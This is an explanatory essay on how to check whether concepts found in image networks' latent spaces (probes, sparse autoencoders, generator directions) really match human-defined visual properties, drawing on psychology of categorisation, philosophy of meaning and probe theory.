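# Checking whether concepts found in a neural network's latent space match human-defined visual properties

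## What a discovered concept is, and what it means for it to match a property

A neural network that classifies photographs works in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer, and the last layer outputs a score for every class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The numbers in between are the network's activations. Training pushes them towards whatever values make the final scores correct. Nobody assigns them a meaning, but some patterns among them seem to stand for things people have words for, such as stripes, wheels, fur and horses. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks call these patterns concepts, and usually search for them with an optimiser, a program that adjusts numbers to make some score as good as it can.

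An optimiser returns only a list of weights, and a person (or nowadays a language model) supplies the word "horse". That word can be wrong in a way that is hard to notice, because photographs that contain horses also contain many other things.

### From a photograph to a latent

A colour photograph typically enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network, the older standard design, turns this grid into coarser grids with many more values, or channels, at each position. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) get a single vector from such a layer by unrolling a grid of width w, height h and c channels into a list of w × h × c activations. The list has 100,352 entries for a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the picture into patches and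 computes one vector, an embedding, for each patch. Many models add a vector for the whole picture.

Either way, the picture is now a point in the layer's latent space, which has one dimension per entry of the activation vector. A latent is any single number computed from that point. The simplest latent is a neuron, which is one entry of the vector. Another kind is a position along a direction, computed by multiplying the activation vector a entry by entry with a list of weights v of the same length and adding up the products (a·v). A unit of a sparse autoencoder, explained below, is also a latent. A visual property is a feature of images that people define in words and can judge by looking, such as "striped" or "contains a horse".

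Someone might label a latent "horse" because its values are high on photographs of horses and low on other photographs. But horses are usually photographed on pasture, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Probing the Probes*. Grass is then a spurious feature, because it predicts the property in the available images but is not part of it. Suppose the collection has 50 photographs of horses, 45 of them on grass, and 50 photographs without horses, 5 of them on grass. A latent that follows only grass would sort 90 of the 100 correctly, and anyone who looked only at that figure would take it for a decent horse detector.

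### How an optimiser finds a candidate, and where the name comes in

The most direct method is to give the optimiser labelled examples. An analyst interested in stripes runs a set of photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through the network. The optimiser then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations a which set a photograph came from. A linear probe consists of weights v and an offset b, chosen so that a·v + b is positive for the first set and negative for the second. The points where a·v + b = 0 form a flat boundary through latent space, and v is the direction at right angles to it. Kim and colleagues named v the concept activation vector, or CAV. In one case, they needed only 30 pictures per concept, which they took from an image search engine.

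Here the analyst names the concept before training, by choosing which photographs count as "striped". The labelled dataset alone defines what the word means, as de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) make explicit in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*. If every horse in the labelled photographs stands on grass, nothing in the training favours a boundary based on horses over one based on grass. Some boundary is also easy to find. With 50 photographs on each side and far more dimensions than photographs, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 objects they tried. Kim and colleagues warn that even randomly chosen images will produce a CAV.

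Other methods do without labels and break the activations up into recurring parts. Stack the activation vectors of many images as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of D is a direction in latent space, and each row of Z lists how much of each direction an image contains. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that a family of methods fits this formula and that the methods differ only in their constraints. Clustering allows each image exactly one direction. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows several but forbids negative numbers, so parts can add up but never cancel. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places non-negative matrix factorisation between clustering, whose descriptions are extremely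 sparse, and principal component analysis, which describes every image with some amount of every direction.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the member of this family that currently gets the most attention. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector a into a longer vector z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild a from z:

z = σ((a − c)E) and â = zD + c

E and D are matrices that the optimiser adjusts, c is an offset, and σ sets negative values to zero. The basic version minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of z, and it penalises active units so that most stay at zero for any given image. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest entries. This objective uses no human labels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*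 that an SAE can be sparse, rebuild its input well and have neatly separated directions with no guarantee that those directions correspond to concepts people would recognise.

A concept is named after it is found. Someone looks at the images that activate a unit most strongly and tries to identify what they share. An SAE can have more than 100,000 units, too many to check by hand, so the usual approach, described in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), is to ask a language model for the common theme. Either way, the images may share several properties. If they all show brown horses on grass, then "horse", "brown" and "pasture" fit equally well. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which two SAE units were active on nearly the same images and regions, although one had to do with whether a pattern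 was present and the other with how dense it was.

The match can also depend on the direction of the search. One can start from the property and ask which units are active on all the tigers, or start from a unit and ask what its images have in common. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two answers can differ, using the example of a unit that is active on every tiger and also on cars. Any search for "tiger" will find this unit, even though "tiger" is a bad name for it.

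The remaining family of methods works on networks that generate images. A generator computes a picture from a starting vector, so its latent space is the space of starting vectors, and moving a vector along a direction shows how that direction changes the picture. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained a set of directions together with a second network, which received the pictures from before and after a move and predicted which direction had caused the change and how large the step was. This training favoured directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. Eleven human assessors then judged whether each direction acted consistently and changed a single, easily interpreted thing. The results suggest that directions can be easy to tell apart without being interpretable to people. For a generator of anime faces, the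 second network identified the correct direction 99% of the time, but the assessors accepted only 26% of the directions on average, compared with 69% for a generator of everyday objects and animals.

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, objected that researchers in earlier work of this kind had labelled a handful of directions themselves, after the fact. They instead showed crowd workers pairs of pictures and collected 5,120 free descriptions of what had changed. For one direction, applied to a cottage, the workers used the words snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud and cold. To find a direction for each word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building", and estimated the individual directions by regression.

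Researchers have since applied the same idea to diffusion models, the kind of generator behind most text-to-image systems. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) takes two pictures made from one prompt, computes how the prompt's internal vector would have to shift to make the first picture more like the second, and decomposes thousands of such shifts into directions. For "elf", one direction might lead to Christmas helpers and another to armoured warriors. Here too, the directions are named only after they are found. According to *SCALEX* (2025), unsupervised searches in diffusion models have relied on manual inspection to interpret their directions.

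### Four claims that go under one name

When someone reports that a network "has a horse latent", the report can mean any of the following.

1. The latent separates these labelled images.
2. The latent follows the property on all images.
3. The latent changes when the property changes and nothing else does.
4. The network uses the latent in computing its output.

People slide from one to another without noticing, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

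Separating the labelled images is the weakest of these claims, as the grass latent with its 90 correct answers shows. Zhang and colleagues make the difference precise by treating a property as the set of images that have it, and a latent as the set of images on which it is active. A latent *detects* the property if its set includes every image with the property, even if it includes others too. It *separates* the property if the two sets are identical within the available data, and the error is the share of images in only one of the sets. If every horse in a collection stands on grass and every patch of grass has a horse on it, a grass latent separates the horse images with zero error, and no score computed from those labels alone can reveal that it tracks grass instead of horses. Zhang and colleagues use a stronger term, *approximation*, for agreement that extends beyond the data. This still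 differs slightly from agreement on all images, because latent space also contains points that no photograph produces.

A latent matches a property if it follows that property on all images. These include images where the property appears without its usual companions, such as the horse on the beach, and images where the companions appear without the property, such as an empty pasture. They need not include images that people disagree about, so a fair test uses standard examples, which competent people agree clearly have or clearly lack the property. Nobody can check every image, so evidence for a match always comes from a subset, and it is stronger when that subset includes horses without grass and grass without horses.

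One criterion for a match is that the latent changes when only the property changes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) argue for testing this directly, because a latent can correlate with a label through co-occurrence or background cues. They build pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly in one and a striped belly in the other. A latent that responds only to grass can correlate with the label "horse", but it would fail such a test because its activation stays the same when the horse is removed from the pasture.

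A latent that mixes two properties can still change when one of them does. Suppose a latent adds 1 for a horse and 1 for grass. Removing the horse from the pasture lowers its value from 2 to 1, as it should. But the value is also 1 for the horse on the beach, so no threshold can separate that image from the empty pasture. Changing with the property is therefore necessary for a match but not sufficient. The latent must also stay the same when the grass changes and the horse does not. It matches the horse property if it passes both tests from any starting image, with the second test applied to grass and everything else that might accompany a horse.

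Whether the network uses a concept is a separate question, and the main one Kim and colleagues wanted to answer. Their method tests whether the score for a class, say "zebra", would rise if the activations moved a tiny step along the CAV for "striped". If h is the class score as a function of the activations a, and v is the CAV, the score rises when the slope ∇h(a)·v is positive. They report the share of zebra images for which this is true. To guard against meaningless CAVs, they retrain each one many times, typically 500, against fresh random images and discard those whose shares do not differ consistently from 0.5. This filters out noise well, but not a confound such as grass, which appears in the horse images in every run.

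A network may well rely on grass when it scores "horse", in which case the mislabelled latent would influence the output even though its name is wrong. Gu and colleagues make the general point that a changed class prediction does not identify the visual property behind it. A latent found by a probe could also match "horse" perfectly and have no effect on the output, because a probe can detect information in the activations that later layers don't use. Influence on the output matters a great deal to someone auditing a classifier, but it doesn't show that a latent matches a property.

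### Who gets questioned

Unsupervised concepts have no names at first, so somebody has to look at the images and argue for an interpretation, whereas a CAV takes its name from its training labels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers often scrutinise unsupervised concepts but rarely question supervised ones. They attribute this to confirmation bias, where an analyst who asked for a "horse" direction assumes that the resulting direction represents "horse".

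There seems to be little reason to check the labels on unsupervised concepts more closely than those on supervised probes. Rocchi and colleagues show that supervised and unsupervised methods both produce a set of directions in latent space, and differ in how they select it. SAE units have their own problems, including a tendency to merge concepts that occur together. But training rewards a probe for using grass whenever grass helps separate images with the concept from images without it, so if anything, probe labels need closer checking. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined probes with visualisation tools that researchers had mostly used for unsupervised concepts, and found that directions named after objects also captured a good deal of background.

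## How people judge standard examples, and what those judgements can settle

We can check a latent's name only against what people say when they look at the images, because no instrument measures whether a shirt is striped or a photograph contains a horse. Any test of a match therefore depends heavily on standard examples, which are images on which competent people agree. Psychologists have studied such judgements since around 1970, mostly without neural networks in mind, and their results are a good guide to which images make a good test.

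### How a set of standard examples is made

Much depends on how the pictures are chosen. For *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) wanted pictures of six kinds of object: cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. For each kind, two judges searched a large pool for the best example and the worst one that still clearly belonged. They then added 13 pictures at roughly equal steps between the two. This method guarantees some odd examples. Vision researchers, including Kim and colleagues, have often used what a search engine returned. The builders of ImageNet, the photograph collection that dominated the field in the 2010s, also started from search engines, but kept only the pictures that enough crowd workers confirmed. This filter removes wrong pictures and presumably some correct but puzzling ones.

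The wording of the question also matters. Rosch and Mervis asked 32 students to rate each picture from 1 to 7 for how well it fitted their idea of the category. To explain the task, they told the students that an orange-red is still red, though a poorer example than a "true" red, and that a retriever is a doggier dog than a Pekinese. A rating of this kind doesn't tell us whether a picture shows a dog at all.

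People's answers are usually turned into a label by majority vote. In 2022, Lovering and Pavlick's *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* compared such votes with known labels. They generated artificial images in 18 invented classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a clean or fuzzy outline. After seeing three examples of every class, 150 crowd workers sorted new images into the classes. The majority answer agreed with the designed label 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, and people regularly confused classes that differed only in the fuzziness of the outline. Lovering and Pavlick still treated the designed labels as the truth, on the grounds that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. That is reasonable for images generated to fit a class, but photographs from the web have no designed labels, so the majority vote usually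 has to serve as the truth.

A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. Suppose ten people look at two photographs, and all ten see a horse in the first but only six see one in the second. Both photographs get the same majority label. Recording the shares, 1.0 and 0.6, keeps the difference, although a share from ten people is only a rough estimate. Another ten people could easily give four or eight yeses for the second photograph.

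*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) uses data that preserve disagreement between people. Ninety-two Dutch and French speakers named 192 pictures of household containers, and the data give the proportion of people who used each word for each container. Rosch and Mervis discarded disagreement when they compiled lists of what objects have in common. If their two judges disagreed about whether an object had an attribute, they did not credit the object with it.

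### Typical, atypical and borderline cases

People find some members of a category better examples than others, and psychologists call this typicality. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Rosch and Mervis suspected that typicality comes from what Wittgenstein called family resemblance, in which each member shares features with some others, but few or no features are common to all.

Rosch and Mervis gave 400 students the names of everyday things, 20 from each of six broad categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles, and allowed a minute and a half per name to list its attributes. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up each item's weights to get its family resemblance score. An attribute shared by 15 of the 20 vehicles would add 15 points to the score of each of those vehicles. They compared the order of these scores with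 that of typicality ratings from an earlier study, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94 for the six categories. For the pictures of objects such as cars and chairs, it ranged from 0.69 (lamps) to 0.94 (cars).

Rosch and Mervis found that four of the categories had only one attribute common to all 20 members, and two had none. Yet students and audiences who heard this result insisted that there must be many. Rosch and Mervis explained this mistake by counting the attributes that the best examples share. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had 2. For fruit the figures were 16 and 0. People think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and those examples do have a lot in common. Someone who names a latent after looking only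 at its most strongly activating images could easily make the same mistake.

Typicality also depends on which other category the examples are contrasted with. In one experiment, students learned to tell two groups of letter strings apart. Within one group, every string shared letters with the others to the same degree, and when the other group had no letters in common with it, the students ranked the strings as about equally good examples. Rosch and Mervis then taught new students the same kind of group alongside a contrasting group that shared anywhere from none to all five of a string's letters. On a ranking from 1 to 6, strings with little overlap averaged 5.3 and strings with the most overlap averaged 1.8. If this also holds for photographs, the horses that seem clearest in a comparison with fire engines may not be the clearest in a comparison with donkeys.

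Colour may be a partial exception. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay showed speakers of 20 languages a chart of 329 colour chips and asked them to mark the best example of each basic colour word and the range it covered. The best examples were similar across speakers and languages, but the boundaries varied even when the same person drew them again. Rosch and Mervis suggest that the best examples of colours probably have a physiological basis and stand out before anyone learns the category, whereas for most categories people form their idea of a best example from the members they encounter. This gives some reason to expect standard examples of "red" to be more consistent than those of "furniture".

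The linguist William Labov studied boundaries with drawings of cups and bowls. His subjects named the typical shapes consistently but disagreed about the intermediate ones, as *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) recounts. Labov turned the pattern into a formula, which Jurafsky and Matsumoto (2017), in *Wittgenstein and Word Meaning*, reproduce. Let r be the amount by which the ratio of a vessel's width to its depth departs from 1. Up to some value r_b, everybody says "cup". From there to a larger value r_t, the probability of "cup" falls in a straight line:

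P(cup) = (r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b)

If r_b were 0.5 and r_t were 1.5, half the people would call a vessel twice as wide as it is deep (r = 1) a cup. Features such as a handle, a saucer or use for hot drinks each raise r_b, so everyone may still call a wider vessel a cup if it has them.

Contents mattered too, since people called an ambiguous vessel a bowl once it held food. This makes it hard to separate a property from the things that usually accompany it, because food is not part of the vessel's shape but does affect how people use the word. For the Dutch and French container names, the experimenters told participants to ignore the contents. An analyst testing a latent also has to decide in advance whether such context counts. The decision is easy for horses, because nobody thinks a pasture makes an animal more of a horse. It is harder for "kitchen" or "bowl", where a latent that responds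 to the food may match how people actually use the word.

Differences between people explain only part of the disagreement about borderline cases, because individuals also change their own answers. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then asked them again a month later. The students agreed with each other and with their earlier answers that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about bookends. Across all items, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions, according to Verheyen, White and Égré in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*. A replication by other researchers found 19% and 10%.

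In their own experiment, published in 2019, Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students 132 such questions twice, a month apart. The students changed their answers on 16% of the questions about fish, sports and tools. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary images, because most of these items were chosen to be borderline. The items on which nobody changed their answer were all clear members of their categories: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axe and hammer, as well as people as things to rescue from a burning house.

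Verheyen and colleagues also distinguished two reasons for disagreement. Two people may both think that a sport requires physical effort but differ over whether hiking takes enough. Or one may require effort and the other competition, so they disagree about chess. A statistical model that sorted the answers into two groups by criterion put 73% of the students in a different group at the second session for at least one category. Differences in criteria limit how far a pooled label can be trusted. If half the raters require effort and half require competition, hiking and chess might both score 0.5 even though no rater hesitated about either. A latent with the value 0.5 for both would match the average rating but not any individual rater's concept of a sport.

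Atypical examples are easy to confuse with borderline ones. A penguin is an atypical bird but clearly a bird, whereas people are unsure whether bookends are furniture. In 1998, Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, plotting the probability that people judged an item to belong to a category against the item's typicality. The probability rose with typicality along a threshold curve, but some items deviated from it systematically. Some of these deviations came from unfamiliar items and from associations unrelated to membership. A low typicality rating is therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether an item belongs to the category.

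### Why agreement on examples leaves the property open

Suppose the analyst has done all this well. The images are clear, the raters unanimous, and the latent is high on every horse and low on everything else. There is still an old philosophical argument that this doesn't establish what the latent follows. In terms of latents, it runs:

1. The test set contains finitely many images, each with a label.
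2. For any such set, many different properties give every image in it the same label and differ on images outside it.
3. Any score that depends only on the latent's values and the labels for these images is the same whichever of those properties the analyst has in mind.
4. So no such score can tell which of those properties the latent follows.

The second premise follows from counting. If only 20 images were possible and 12 of them were labelled, each of the other 8 could have the property or lack it, so 2⁸ = 256 different properties would fit all the labels. With real images, far more are unlabelled, so vastly more properties fit.

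Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "green" and "grue" lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds dug up after that date.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a similar puzzle about meaning. If someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The puzzle is what makes it true that they meant addition all along. Kripke argues that it isn't enough that they would have said 125 if asked for 68 + 57, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and what someone would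 say doesn't establish what they ought to say.

The latent's values on the test images fit many properties, as in Goodman's puzzle, and the raters' past uses of "horse" fit many meanings, as in Kripke's. If we accept the argument in full, this evidence can't settle which property the latent represents or what the raters mean by "horse".

A common reply is that the candidates are not equally good. David Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), held that some properties are more natural than others, and that our words refer to natural properties where these fit our usage. On this view, green is more natural than grue. Goodman had already noted that the date in grue's definition is a weak reason to call it artificial, because what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise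 green) would need a date to define "green".

This difficulty is practical for neural networks, because the properties that are simple for a network depend on its training and may not be the ones that seem simple to people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared the dimensions behind people's similarity judgements with those in a network trained to classify photographs. The human dimensions mostly reflected meaning, while the network's mostly reflected visual appearance. "Green across the lower half" might well be simpler for such a network than "horse". Restricting the search to linear probes doesn't help much, because a linear boundary that separates the examples is easy to find when there are far more dimensions than photographs. Some rival properties, such as "pasture", are also as natural as "horse".

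The more useful reply is to add cases on which the rivals differ. People can judge pictures they have never seen before, so the standard is not limited to the labels already collected. Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, also relies on this: we accept that someone has grasped addition when their answers keep agreeing with the community's. For example, the rival "horse or pasture" matches "horse" on every photograph in a set of horses, fire engines and cats on sofas. Adding a photograph of an empty pasture separates the two, and it is a standard example because nobody would say it contains a horse.

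No finite number of added test images can rule out every rival interpretation. For example, no test run before 2031 can distinguish "horse" from "horse, or a pasture photographed in 2031". Unnaturalness seems a good enough reason to dismiss such candidates, since nobody has a reason to expect them in a network. But testing with actual images is still needed to rule out things that often appear with horses, such as grass, fences and riders. A claimed match is only as good as the list of rivals the test could have exposed, and 10,000 more images of horses on grass would not add to that list.

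### Typical examples have typical surroundings

Testing different rival properties requires different images. The table shows the labels that four photographs would get under each of four candidate properties. People would agree on whether each photograph contains a horse.

| Photograph | Horse | Pasture | Horse or pasture | Horse and pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on a pasture | yes | yes | yes | yes |
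| Cat on a sofa | no | no | no | no |
| Horse on a beach | yes | no | yes | no |
| Empty pasture | no | yes | yes | no |

A search for clear examples is likely to produce the top two rows, and all four candidates pass on both. The horse on the beach rules out "pasture" and "horse and pasture", but only the empty pasture rules out "horse or pasture". A latent with the wrong name can therefore still pass a test set that includes unusual horses but no pastures without horses.

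Using only clear cases can make a grass latent look like a better match for "horse" than it is. Suppose the analyst takes the earlier collection of 100 photographs, of which a grass latent sorted 90 correctly, and drops every photograph that caused any hesitation. This might remove the five horses off the grass, because they were half hidden in stables, and the five non-horses on grass, because some were donkeys in the distance. Raters would then agree more often, and the grass latent's score would rise from 90% to 100%.

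Psychological research gives some reason to expect this. Typical members of a category share the most attributes with each other, so in a set of typical horses a latent could track many things other than the property itself. Typical members also share the fewest attributes with neighbouring categories. For their pictures of chairs and cars, Rosch and Mervis found rank correlations of −0.67 and −0.86 between typicality and the number of attributes shared with the closest neighbouring categories. Typical positives and typical negatives therefore differ in many respects, almost any of which will separate them. Most of the attributes in these experiments belonged to the objects themselves, so extending the findings to backgrounds is an inference, though a fairly safe one for photographs of animals. Networks do seem to pick up on such associations. *Human alignment of neural network representations*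 mentions a study of 11 networks by Aminoff and colleagues, in which objects that occur together, such as bicycles and helmets, had more similar representations than unrelated objects.

Typical examples are still useful for checking whether a latent responds to the property at all, and a latent that fails on them needs no further testing. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that people also learn a category more easily from typical examples. But examples that work well for teaching people a word can be poor for finding out what a latent has learned.

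A test of a horse latent needs both kinds of atypical example. One is an ordinary horse in an unusual place, and digitally replacing backgrounds can produce many of these. The other is an unusual horse, such as a Shetland pony or a horse lying on its back, which shows whether the latent responds to horses in general or only to the standard side view.

To find contrasting examples, Rosch and Mervis asked 24 students to imagine that they had guessed "chair" in a guessing game and learned that the answer was wrong but very close, and then to say what they would guess next. The most frequent answers were sofa, stool and cushion, and for "car" they were truck, bus and motorcycle. The same question about "horse" would probably yield donkeys, zebras and cows, which test whether a latent confuses horses with similar animals. It would not yield an empty pasture, because a pasture does not resemble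 a horse. Finding things that often appear with horses requires a different question, such as what else people expect to see in a photograph of a horse.

People disagree about whether borderline examples, such as mules or carousel horses, count as horses. These examples don't belong in an accuracy score, because there is no agreed answer to compare the latent's response with. They can still show whether the latent's boundary for the concept roughly matches people's, provided that the analyst has recorded how many people called each example a horse.

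### When to compare graded values with graded ratings

A latent has a numerical value for every image, so its values can be compared directly with people's ratings. Researchers have often made this comparison with the internal representations of whole networks. An early study, *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, found that networks trained only to classify photographs could predict typicality ratings to a substantial degree. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) described the correlations in recent work as modest and the range of concepts as small. It extended the comparison to 10 vision models, 8 language models and 27 concepts.

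Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, combined vision transformers trained on five different tasks with three accounts of how people organise a category. In one account, people compare an image with a single prototype, and in another they compare it with stored examples. A model's score should be judged against the consistency of the human ratings, because a correlation of 0.5 is poor if people agree almost perfectly but about as high as possible if they barely agree.

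Comparing a latent with human judgements of typicality can mislead when the property is simply present or absent. A latent for "contains a dog" need not be higher for a retriever than for a Pekinese, as long as both are clearly above the threshold. Requiring a correlation with typicality would penalize a latent that detects dogs correctly. Wrongly accepting a latent because it correlates with typicality seems more dangerous. If the most typical horse photographs have the most grass in them, a latent that tracks grass will also correlate with typicality, and the analyst may take the correlation as a sign of something humanlike.

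Graded ratings are appropriate when a property comes in degrees and raters are judging the degree, as in "How densely striped is this?" Gu and colleagues described two SAE units, one that responds to the presence of a pattern and another that responds to its density. These units would look much the same when compared with yes/no labels. Density ratings could distinguish them, preferably using objects of the same kind on similar backgrounds so that nothing else varies with the stripes.

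The share of people who say yes is the better measure of where a boundary lies, as in Labov's drawings. That share should come from enough raters to be stable, and the analyst should check that it doesn't average two groups who use different criteria. Reaction times can reveal differences in typicality even when everyone gives the same answer. In Rosch and Mervis's letter-string experiment, people who had already learned the groups took 560 milliseconds to classify the most typical strings of one type and 692 milliseconds to classify the least typical. In *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations*, Durovic, Mur and colleagues use reaction times to test whether CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, captures the typicality of human actions.

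Comparing a network's dimensions directly with human dimensions can show a weaker match than looking at examples suggests. The network dimensions in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* seemed interpretable, and experiments with human observers supported this impression. When compared with the human dimensions, however, they were only approximations and lacked the consistency one would expect if each stood for a single visual or semantic property.

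## What mathematics says an optimiser will and will not find

After people label the images, an optimiser must turn the labelled images into a latent. Some of the ways this can fail follow from theorems, so an analyst can know about them before running anything.

### A hundred images in a hundred thousand dimensions

There are 2³ = 8 ways to label three points on a sheet of paper yes or no. If the points are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the yeses from the noes in every case. There are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square, and a straight line can separate the labels in 14 of them. In the other two, opposite corners have the same label and neighbouring corners have different ones.

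Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For N points in d dimensions, barring coincidences such as three points on a line, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. As long as N is at most d + 1, this comes to 2^N, which is every possible labelling. The reason is simple. A probe that gives +1 for every yes and −1 for every no has to satisfy one equation per image, and it has d weights and an offset to do it with. With 100 photographs and a layer of 100,352 activations, that makes 100 equations in 100,353 unknowns, which practically always have a solution.

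So a probe could perfectly separate 100 photographs of horses and other things even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. The perfect separation that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found on their training images is expected from the count, and is no evidence that the network represents any of their objects. Perfect separation only becomes informative with far more images. When the number of images N reaches 2(d + 1), a boundary still exists for half of all labellings, and beyond that the share drops quickly. This threshold is about 200,000 images for the layer above, and 1,538 for an embedding of 768 numbers.

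Testing on new photographs exposes pure memorisation, since a probe trained on coin tosses gets only about half of them right.

### Checking a probe against random labels

A more careful check measures how much of a probe's score comes from its own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran this check on the language model ELMo. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the model's activations, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. Because each word's tag stayed the same, a probe that memorised the tags would also score well on new sentences. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

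A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy could easily come from its much greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular precaution at the time, did not reliably help.

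High selectivity does not show that a network encodes the target property, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to. In the collection of 100 photographs described earlier, a probe that follows grass gets 90% right. A control probe trained on shuffled labels gets about 50% right on new photographs, so the grass probe has a selectivity of about 40 points. Shuffling breaks the label's link to the grass as well as its link to the horse, so high selectivity cannot show which of the two a probe follows.

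A better control leaves the suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one with language models. Its probes predict which hidden states along a chain of reasoning will succeed in a later test. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, so they had picked up more than position.

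For horses, the analyst would shuffle the labels separately among the photographs with grass and those without. After shuffling, 45 of the 50 photographs with grass still have the label "horse", as do 5 of the 50 without. A control probe can therefore learn grass and score 90%, so a probe that detects grass has a selectivity of zero. A probe that detected horses would score 100% on the true labels and beat its control by 10 points. But someone has to think of grass first and label it.

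Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, although another of the paper's tests suggested that this probe did little learning of its own. The paper's explanation is that activations may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. If the activations record which word is present, the random tag assigned to that word is not hard to predict.

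### Why a perfect property feature does not keep grass out

A probe for horses will often use grass even if the network has a feature that separates horses from everything else without error and grass therefore adds no accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

Their result concerns maximum-margin probes. A probe's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training image, and a maximum-margin probe has the boundary that makes this distance as large as possible. The lemma assumes that:

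- the network stays fixed, and stores the property's features p and the spurious features s in separate entries of the activation vector;
- p alone separates the two classes perfectly, with a boundary through the zero point;
- among the images nearest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only p, s also separates the two classes.

Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe gives s a weight other than zero.

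A two-dimensional example illustrates this. Let p measure how clearly a horse is visible and s how much grass there is, with negative values for less than average. The training set has horses at (p, s) = (1, 0.5) and (3, −1), and non-horses at the mirror points (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 1). The clean probe has weights (1, 0), so grass does not affect its score. The tilted probe has weights (1, 0.5). An image's signed distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is √1.25 ≈ 1.12 for the tilted probe. A horse image with a negative distance is misclassified.

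| Image | (p, s) | Distance, clean probe | Distance, tilted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint horse, some grass (training) | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Clear horse on a beach (training) | (3, −1) | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| Very faint horse on a beach (new) | (0.3, −1) | 0.30 | −0.18 |

Both probes classify all the training images correctly, but tilting raises the margin from 1 to 1.12, so the optimiser selects the tilted probe. No other direction gives a larger margin, because a boundary through zero can't be further from (1, 0.5) than zero is. The tilted probe misclassifies the new horse, which the clean probe classifies correctly.

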